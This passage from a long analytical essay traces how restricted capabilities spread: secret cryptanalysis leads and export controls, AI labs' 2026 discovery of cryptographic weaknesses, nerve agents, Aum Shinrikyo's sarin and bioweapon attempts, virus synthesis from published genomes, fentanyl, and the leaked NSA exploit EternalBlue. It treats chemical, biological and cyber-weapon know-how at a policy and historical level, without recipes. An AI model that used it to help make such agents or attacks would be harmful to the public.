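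| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM and the NSA | 1990 | about 16 years |
| Linear cryptanalysis | none | 1993 | none known |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | 1994, NSA | 1998 | about 4 years |
| MD5 collision able to forge a certificate | February 2010, makers of Flame | 2007 | none known |

The table has too few cases to establish that leads declined steadily, from 16 years in the 1970s to nothing by 2010, as the academic field grew. GCHQ's leads of the 1970s were already short, and recent leads have had less time to come to light.

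The cases fit the idea that a restricted capability becomes public when the first follower willing to share it catches up. Each disclosure came from people whose profession rewards publication, so an observer could have identified the likely source beforehand. None of the techniques first became public through a leak. Publication also gave other specialists most of what they needed to use the techniques, since a reader who understood Biham and Shamir's paper could program the attack without training at the NSA.

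### Export controls and the spread of encryption

Governments also tried to restrict encryption that was no longer secret. American law classed it as a munition, so exporting strong encryption software required a licence. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that even publishing papers on the subject might break the law. Academics kept publishing, so the controls of the 1990s applied mainly to products whose underlying mathematics was available in any good library.

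The main export control was a limit on key length. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but from 1992 a software company could get quick permission to export a product only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. At the end of 1996 the government began to allow exports with 56-bit keys by companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000.

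Export controls could do little to stop free software from spreading. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. Within days of its release in the United States, copies were circulating abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The law restricted software on a disk but not the same program printed in a book, so supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer.

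People outside the United States also wrote their own encryption software. In 1995, Tatu Ylönen in Finland released SSH, a program for logging in securely to distant computers, and Eric Young in Australia released SSLeay, a free version of the encryption in Netscape's browser. SSLeay later grew into the widely used OpenSSL. Another Australian program, Fortify, switched on the full-strength encryption in Netscape's export version.

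*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), a survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries eighteen months earlier. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 used strong ciphers, and Hoffman's team judged the foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average.

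In January 2000 the American government largely gave up its export controls, allowing companies to export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Sixteen years later, when officials were again discussing a legal requirement for access to encrypted messages, Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States, 112 of them from Germany. The foreign total was lower than before, but the two teams searched in different ways and both probably missed many small products, so the drop doesn't mean that the industry had shrunk.

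These counts are good evidence that the controls failed to deny access. A foreign government, company or criminal who wanted strong encryption in 1999 had many suppliers beyond the reach of American law. The counts are weaker evidence that buyers were protected, since a listed product may have few users or serious faults. For example, from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to sell rigged equipment to governments that trusted the company because it was Swiss.

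The argument for the controls is that they limited how many people used strong encryption. Most people use whatever encryption their browser or telephone provides, so a limit on a few large American companies affected millions of customers who would never look for a Finnish alternative. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong cryptography abroad, although it recommended relaxing them gradually. A company that had to maintain two versions of a product, or negotiate with the NSA over each one, also had a reason to leave encryption out.

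It is uncertain how much the controls delayed the spread of encryption. Foreign users of American browsers spent about five years with weak keys by default. But encryption remained far from universal long after the limits ended. At the end of 2015, only about 40% of the pages Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection, and WhatsApp did not finish encrypting all its users' messages until April 2016. Cost, inconvenience and lack of interest must explain most of the delay in the sixteen years after the limits ended.

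After the policy ended, many servers kept supporting the weakened export-grade keys so that old software could still connect. In 2015, researchers found two ways to trick modern browsers into using these keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (David Adrian and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 8% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to one of these attacks, called Logjam. The attacks exposed Americans as well as foreigners. The controls had made it easier for a few years to surveil people who were not trying hard to avoid it, but they were still creating security risks fifteen years after they ended.

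### The weaknesses found in 2026

Two companies now hold a new secret lead in cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. It called these discoveries, together with the existing concern about quantum computers, a "significant threat", as WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, and a large enough one could break RSA and the other common public-key systems, but none that large exists yet. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, which its designers expect to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

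In its advisory, the NSA told people who run or supply national security systems to list the cryptography they depend on and to replace anything vulnerable faster, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* added that systems that can't be fixed at once should be isolated and monitored. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices sounded calmer, finding no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems, but they expected that criminals and hostile states would eventually have AI with such abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

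Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and are not programming errors that a software update could correct. The companies had reported them to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

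The two companies have not disclosed which systems are weak, how the attacks work, what an attack would cost or exactly when they discovered the weaknesses. It is also not public whether they found the same weakness, or how much of the work the models did without human help. "Weaknesses" could mean anything from a modest reduction in a calculation that remains impossible to an attack that a rich government could afford.

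Outsiders have looked for clues in what other companies did next. Within two days of the advisory, Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, began moving away from P-256. P-256 is a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method that does the same jobs as RSA with shorter keys. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so a criminal who broke one of their keys could impersonate any site. In November 2026 authorities with P-256 keys signed 173 million new certificates, 27.5% of the total, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

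CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reported that several cryptographers had already named P-256 as the likely target, partly because the NSA had dropped it from its recommendations in 2015. The labs and the NSA have not confirmed the guess. Mozilla said publicly that it had no inside information, though Infobae reported its understanding that there had been a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis, which needs no quantum computer. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptography consultant, told CNA that the browser makers' moves did not imply a practical break of P-256.

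Separately, Anthropic published four papers on 30 November about lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. The main result is a quantum algorithm that would solve some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is slower than existing attacks, according to Anthropic's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduced. Three independent researchers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

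The lattice result still matters to designers. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular and efficient kind behind both standards, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. A group of more than 20 outside cryptographers reviewed the work. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes their advice that everyone continue moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic said the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

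Rumours about RSA had started before any of this was public. In late November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast method for finding the prime factors of large numbers, which would break RSA. He didn't know how much to believe them and later struck the comment out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). An app developer then posted that a lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* pointed out that no lab had publicly claimed such a break. In the largest related feat it reported, an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break a much smaller, 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about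 ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

The joint statement neither lists RSA among the weak systems nor rules it out. According to Infobae, Google's certificate authority responded by making RSA chains its default, which suggests that Google doesn't consider RSA the more urgent problem. This is only indirect evidence about RSA's security, since it reflects Google's judgment and it isn't clear how much Google knows.

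The two labs plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They had previously expected to take several more years. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies longer, until 2030 or 2031 depending on the use, to move their most valuable systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Whether others can move in time depends partly on how long the lead lasts. Messages already sent are a harder problem. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

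The length of this lead can't yet be calculated because its starting date is secret and no outsider has published the methods. But two companies found them separately, apparently within months of each other, so the first follower has already caught up. Neither company will share the methods, which keeps them from the public. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies replied in effect that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

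The precedents differ on how long the details might stay secret. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years, but they had few competitors and never announced that there was anything to find. In 2026 thousands of cryptographers know that a weakness exists and that an AI model helped to find it, and many of them suspect P-256. They can also use AI models to look for it, although OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

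## How fast has know-how for making chemical and biological agents spread?

Written knowledge of how to make chemical and biological agents has often spread decades before any known hostile use. Chemists and biologists who read about a new poison or virus still have to make it, which may take skill that the publication doesn't convey, whereas a programmer who reads about a new attack on a cipher can try it on a computer the same week.

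### Nerve agents

Nerve agents are poisons that disable an enzyme the nervous system needs, and a small dose can stop a person's breathing. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, discovered the first one, tabun, by accident on 23 December 1936 while looking for pesticides. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 decree required the company to report the discovery to the German War Office. Schrader's team found sarin, which is more toxic, in 1938.

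Germany took more than five years to go from discovering tabun to mass-producing it. It began building a plant in 1939 at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, but the plant didn't start production for over two years, partly because tabun was so dangerous to handle. At least ten workers died there, according to the University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas*. By the end of the war, Germany had made at least 12,000 tons of tabun but only 60 tons of sarin, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*.

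The Allies missed Germany's nerve agent programme, although a British chemist, Bernard Saunders, had made a related but weaker compound, first described in 1941. According to *Weapons of Fear*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves*, British Army intelligence sent home a detailed report on the interrogation of a German officer who knew about the programme, but officials took no action. The Germans assumed that the Allies had similar weapons because the principles behind nerve agents were common knowledge among chemists. Germany held a lead of more than eight years without knowing it, and never used the weapon, partly because Hitler feared retaliation.

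Germany's lead ended with its defeat, before any follower had caught up through research. *German Poison Gas*, a July 1945 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes how British forces arrested 400 scientists and technicians at the Raubkammer testing ground and questioned them. The Soviet army captured the Dyhernfurth plant almost intact.

The Soviet Union moved the whole German plant to Stalingrad, along with its scientific and technical staff. Production still took ten years to begin, according to *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons* dates industrial production of sarin later still, to 1958–59. On either date, the Soviet Union had the factory and the people who ran it, yet took at least twice as long to start production as Germany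 had taken from Schrader's first accident.

Low priority probably explains a good part of the Soviet delay, though we can't tell from the surviving dates how much. The delay therefore doesn't prove that the skill was hard to transfer. The Soviet atomic bomb took only four years, so the country could move fast when it gave a project priority. The United States made more than 16,000 tons of sarin in the 1950s without a captured factory.

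Know-how spread faster between allies. In 1952, Britain developed VX, the best known of the V-agents, a new and more potent family. It gave the formula to the United States in exchange for information about thermonuclear weapons, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. The Soviet Union, which was not offered the formula, began industrial production of V-agents in 1972, twenty years after the British discovery.

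Other states followed much later. Tucker lists China, Egypt, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia among the countries that acquired chemical weapons during the Cold War. He blames this partly on the weak international response when states used such weapons, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. Iraq made about 210 tons of tabun and 800 tons of sarin in the 1980s, with equipment and materials bought largely from Western companies. In February 1984 it used tabun against Iranian troops at Majnoon Island, which *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* describes as the first use of a nerve agent in war.

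That was 47 years after the discovery. Chemists were discussing these compounds in open journals within ten or twenty years of Schrader's accident, so secrecy was not the obstacle for most of that time. Cost and difficulty explain some of the delay. A review of Dan Kaszeta's history *Toxic* on Wavell Room, a British military website, concluded that successful programmes took large resources and lasting state commitment. Small groups have had a poor record. The Al-Abud network in Iraq, for example, tried and failed to make mustard gas and tabun in 2004. Fear of retaliation and the taboo on chemical weapons must also account for much of the delay, since the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of tons of nerve agent ready and never used it on each other.

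### Aum Shinrikyo

One non-state group, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, made a nerve agent and killed people with it. The cult grew out of a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to bring it about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, and it could spend millions of dollars on weapons. Bleek draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), who interviewed leading members, some of them on death row. It seems nobody had questioned those members in detail about the biological programme before.

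The cult tried biological weapons first. In 1990, after spending millions on a parliamentary election and winning hardly any votes, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent natural poison. Danzig's team estimated that the cult produced 450 metric tons of liquid. The cult sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Later that year the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a police raid.

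The cult started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and made between 10 and 20 tons of material that harmed no one, including members who accidentally inhaled it. Bleek thinks both attempts most likely failed because the cult never had a harmful strain. Even with one, he thinks it would probably have failed, because it was also badly equipped for each of the later stages.

The chemical programme went much better. The cult turned seriously to sarin in 1993. On 27 June 1994 it released the agent in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and harming more than 500, according to Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. Even so, the programme was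 only a partial success by the cult's own standards, because the factory it had built to produce sarin by the ton never worked at that scale.

Aum's chemical and biological programmes are the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison, because both had the same leader, money and intent. Danzig attributed the difference between them to the kind of skill each required. When he presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

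The comparison is flawed because Aum's chief chemist was better prepared for his work than the head of its biological program. The chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's, according to a 1995 US Senate staff report archived by FAS. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, and had little practice with the bacteria he was supposed to grow. Aum may have failed at biology because biological agents are harder to make, or because Endo lacked the right experience.

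The case also shows how unreliable a record of non-use can be. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell during one of the anthrax releases. Police took samples but didn't test them until after the Tokyo attack two years later. If the cult had stopped in 1993, historians might never have learned that it had tried to spread anthrax.

### Viruses built from published sequences

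Meanwhile, biologists have learned to build viruses without a natural sample. A genome is an organism's full genetic sequence, made up of chemical units called bases. Once a virus's genome is in a public database, a laboratory with the right skills can have the corresponding DNA made and produce the virus from it. Researchers do this to develop vaccines and study outbreaks. Four published cases show how this ability has progressed.

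| Published | Virus | Laboratory | Genome length | Reported time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Poliovirus | Stony Brook University, New York | about 7,500 bases | 3 years; about $300,000 |
| 2005 | 1918 influenza | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with partners | about 13,500 bases | almost 10 years to read the genome, then weeks to rebuild the virus; no cost reported |
| 2018 | Horsepox | University of Alberta | about 212,000 bases | about 6 months; about $100,000 |
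| 2020 | SARS-CoV-2 | University of Bern and partners | about 30,000 bases | 1 week after the DNA arrived; no cost reported |

The times in the last column don't all measure the same thing. Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook spent three years on the whole poliovirus project, including working out the method. The week listed for Bern leaves out the wait for suppliers to make and deliver the DNA. A fairer figure for Bern is about six weeks, from the release of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 to the team's first public report in February. That is still much less than three years, for a genome four times as long.

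The horsepox work caused the most alarm because horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it. Horsepox itself is not known to infect people, and David Evans, who led the team, wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. A World Health Organization committee that heard about the work in November 2016 concluded that it had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. But Evans had spent much of his career studying this family of viruses, and work that seemed unexceptional to a committee of specialists might have been out of reach for almost anyone else.

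The price of custom DNA fell steeply over the same period. In *dna synthesis cost data*, Carlson (2022) published figures he had collected since 2000 by phoning companies and searching technical notes. A synthetic gene cost $4 a base in 2003, $1 in 2006 and 15 cents in 2014, so the price of a 1,000-base gene fell from $4,000 to $150.

The fall in price seems to have slowed or stopped since. Carlson's last figure, for 2017, is 2 cents, but BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising between 7 and 15 cents in August 2026, with a median of 11. The two sources may measure different things, since an advertised price is often higher than the lowest one a large customer can get. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* gives a higher range, 10 to 30 euro cents, and points out that the price of writing DNA has fallen much more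 slowly than the price of reading it.

Carlson suggests that DNA prices might even rise, because a designer who has settled on a sequence needs only one copy and cells can make the rest. Demand has therefore grown about as fast as prices have fallen, so the industry's total income has hardly changed in a decade, and many suppliers have gone bankrupt after selling below cost. DNA was never the main expense for a weapons programme, and Aum could easily have afforded it at 2003 prices.

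### Can money buy the skill?

Specialists draw opposite conclusions from this history. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), the political scientist Ouagrham-Gormley compared the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with those of South Africa and Aum. She argued that success depended on how a programme organised its work, how its managers behaved and whether its scientists could learn from one another, as well as on information, equipment and experts. Secrecy hindered all of this, because people who may not talk to each other can't pass on tacit knowledge. In her 2014 book of the same title, she described the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration".

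Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, reached a similar view after interviewing Wimmer's team about the poliovirus synthesis. She found that a step that looked routine on paper depended on experience the laboratory had built up over many years. But her article *Bioweapons proliferation* warned that existing accounts of such tacit knowledge were too vague to help a government judge which countries or groups to worry about.

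A Soviet case supports both. In 1983 Ken Alibek took charge of a new factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was to produce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet site had already developed. He had the documentation, several hundred staff and some colleagues from the original site, but by his account the weapon was not ready until about 1987. The delay resembles the early trouble at the Livermore nuclear laboratory.

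The opposing view is that people can increasingly buy products and services that replace this kind of skill. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. Suppliers now sell kits for procedures that once took a graduate student months to learn, other companies perform the procedures to order, and robots can run them repeatedly. Ouagrham-Gormley counters that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024).

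Which side is closer to right depends on the part of the work. The virus milestones support the view that skill can be bought, at least for making the virus. In 2020 the Bern team could order or look up much of what Wimmer's team had to work out for itself in 2002. But every laboratory in the table was a specialist one, and none of them tried to make a weapon, which would have required further work that no company sells. The milestones show that experts have become faster, but they are poor evidence about beginners. Researchers have only recently begun to test directly, in trials with laboratory novices, whether AI can make up for beginners' lack of skill.

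The evidence from state programmes supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, with a reservation about what she counts as failure. A military programme fails if it can't deliver a reliable weapon that generals are willing to use, but a terrorist might be content with much less. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, so a programme that she considers badly integrated was still producing large amounts of a lethal agent.

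Forecasts based on falling barriers have done badly so far. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the physician Adalja (2015) notes that an American government commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such attack occurred. Adalja admitted that he had often made the same argument about spreading skills in his own lectures, though he added that much tacit knowledge was still needed.

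In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people in the deadliest known bioterrorist attack of recent decades. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for the US Army for two decades. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the one attacker who succeeded already had the skill that Aum lacked.

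The failed forecast and the long quiet since 2001 don't show whether others were unable to make these agents or didn't want to. Looking at a product that was about as technically difficult, and that many people badly wanted to make, can help separate the two explanations.

### Fentanyl, where making it paid

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid painkiller that the Belgian chemist Paul Janssen first made in 1960 and that hospitals still use. Its chemistry was public within a few years. Illegal versions appeared in California in 1979, and several more outbreaks followed over the next three decades.

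None of these outbreaks of illegal fentanyl lasted. According to RAND (2019), an American research organisation, production in those years depended on one or a few capable chemists, and the supply ended when the police found the laboratory. An outbreak in 2005 and 2006 killed about a thousand people in the United States and ended soon after the Mexican authorities closed a single laboratory. For half a century after its invention, fentanyl therefore seemed rather like sarin, in that information about it had been published but very few people outside industry and government could produce it.

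That changed from about 2013. *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (Pardo, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), the study behind RAND's announcement, described an outbreak driven by suppliers, since most people who use opioids don't ask for fentanyl and would prefer to avoid it. Dealers switched because of the price. Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) estimated that fentanyl was perhaps 99% cheaper per dose than heroin at the point of import. At first, poorly supervised Chinese companies made much of the supply and sent it by post. After China banned the whole class of drugs in 2019, Mexican trafficking groups took over most production. In 2022 and 2023, synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 people a year in the United States.

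A scarce chemical skill became common within about a decade once it became steadily profitable. The profit paid for chemists and their mistakes. A drug producer makes batch after batch, hears quickly from buyers if something is wrong, and can train assistants on the job. Aum had to learn in secret with hardly any feedback. It couldn't sell what it made, and its members risked execution for making it.

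The comparison with fentanyl is more relevant to chemical weapons than to biological ones, because fentanyl is made by chemical synthesis. It weakens the idea that the need for tacit skill alone kept nerve agents rare. It can't show that steady demand would spread the ability to make biological weapons as quickly, because by Danzig's account the practical skill they require is harder to learn from a recipe.

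### The three lags

The table gives the capability, access and use lags for each case as far as the dates allow. For fentanyl, "use" means illegal production and sale.

| Capability | Capability lag | Access lag | Use lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents | Soviet production began 13 to 17 years after Germany's | roughly 10 to 20 years for the chemistry; the agents themselves are still not openly available | roughly 27 to 37 years from open publication to first use in war in 1984 (47 from the discovery), and 10 more to first use by a non-state group |
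| Bacterial weapons | Aum never caught up, despite attempts from 1990 to 1993 | no open source of a working weapon | can't be calculated; the 2001 letters probably came from an insider |
| Building a virus from its sequence | 17 months from poliovirus to a second team's synthetic virus | from weeks (SARS-CoV-2) to 14 months or more (horsepox) | no documented hostile use since 2002 |
| Fentanyl | 19 years from the invention in 1960 to the first illegal chemists in 1979 | a few years | about 15 years from open publication to the first outbreak in 1979, and about 50 to lasting mass supply |

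In 2003, a team at Craig Venter's institute in Maryland took two weeks to build the second synthetic virus, which infects only bacteria.

The leaders in virus synthesis published their results almost immediately, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has used the capability for hostile purposes. Because the leaders published the work themselves, this case doesn't really test the claim that a restricted capability becomes public when a willing follower catches up. The claim fails for nerve agents among states, because the British and the Soviets got the secret by winning the war, before their own chemists had found it.

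The long use lags could reflect a shortage of skill, but they could also reflect a shortage of people who wanted to use the weapons. Fentanyl also caused little harm for decades, apart from a few short outbreaks. Someone who measured its use lag in 2012 would have found a published recipe, a handful of capable chemists and very little harm, and might reasonably have expected that to continue.

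## How fast do attack tools made of software spread?

Once someone has written an attack program, anyone with the file can copy it without repeating the work, whereas Aum Shinrikyo needed more labor and materials for each batch of sarin it made.

These programs take advantage of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in other people's software that let an outsider make a computer do something its owner doesn't want, such as hand over files. An exploit is a working method or program that uses such a flaw. If no fix exists yet, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to repair it. Once the flaw is public or the developer has released a fix, called a patch, the flaw becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since then. An N-day remains dangerous on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

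One exploit can work on millions of computers because they all run the same product. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, also point out that a vulnerability is information, so any number of people can hold it at once. Unlike a stolen missile, a copied exploit can be used repeatedly, and its owner, who still has it, may not notice the theft. When hackers published stolen American exploits in 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, a comparison that doesn't capture these differences.

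An exploit also stops working on each computer once its owner installs the patch, whereas a chemical recipe such as Schrader's method for making tabun still works after ninety years.

### EternalBlue

The NSA was using EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit, by the spring of 2012 at the latest. Former employees described it in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted by the Daily Herald. One compared the amount of intelligence it brought in to "fishing with dynamite". At first it crashed so many computers that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, and a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret for about five years.

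In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. How it got them was unclear. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, according to its bulletin *MS17-010* (2017). On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put a large set of Windows tools online, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government agency CISA. The set included EternalBlue.

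Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed twelve exploits from the release. The company had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, four in the March patch and five in 2014 or earlier. The other three did not work on versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

Despite the patch, a program called WannaCry began encrypting the data on hundreds of thousands of computers on 12 May and demanding a ransom. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread the program from one machine to the next without human help. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil. A second attack, NotPetya, followed on 27 June, and The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) linked it to the same exploit. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios'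 *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

The access lag for EternalBlue was therefore about five years, or longer if the NSA started before 2012. The use lag was at most 28 days, from the leak to WannaCry, whereas nerve agents took decades to go from open publication to first use in war. The Shadow Brokers had published finished tools. If they had published only a description of the flaw, attackers would have needed time and talent to build an exploit, according to the Washington Post report.

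EternalBlue became public through a leak, so it is a clear exception to the claim that a restricted capability becomes public when a follower willing to share it catches up.

When the tools leaked, anyone who had installed the March patch was already safe from EternalBlue. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install it before the attack. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, argued that the NSA and Microsoft had done their part but that no senior official had told the public how urgent the update was. Critics of the NSA replied that the world had been lucky, because the Shadow Brokers might have released the tools before Microsoft had a patch.

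### A follower before the leak

At least one foreign group had NSA tools before the public did. The security company Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that hackers attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak, with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later they used it against an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and Axios describes it as linked to China.

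Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with its own exploit, which relied on two Windows zero-day flaws. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, two NSA exploits that later leaked, used one of the same flaws. Symantec did not find Buckeye using EternalBlue.

Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the NSA's program. It thinks the group may have recorded network traffic during an NSA attack and built its own version from what it captured. There is less evidence that Buckeye broke into a poorly protected NSA server or that an insider passed it the tools. If Symantec's main explanation is right, the NSA exposed its tool by using it. This risk is greater for exploits than for codebreaking, because an exploit has to reach the target's computer, where someone may record it. An agency can read intercepted messages for years without revealing its method.

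Buckeye's capability lag can't be calculated because the NSA's starting date for these tools is secret. If they were as old as EternalBlue, the lag was about four years. Buckeye kept the tools to itself, so the public didn't gain access through it. Attackers kept using Buckeye's exploit until at least September 2018, after the group seemed to have disappeared. Microsoft fixed the second of the two flaws in March 2019, almost three years after the first known attack.

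### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A follower can also catch up by finding the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. The rate of rediscovery matters to any agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, because a foreign government or criminal who finds it can use it against citizens of the agency's own country.

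*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined software flaws that a private research group had found and kept secret. There were more than 200, dating from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, at a time when AI models could not yet help.

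Flaws in this collection stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Outsiders found about 5.7% of the secret flaws each year.

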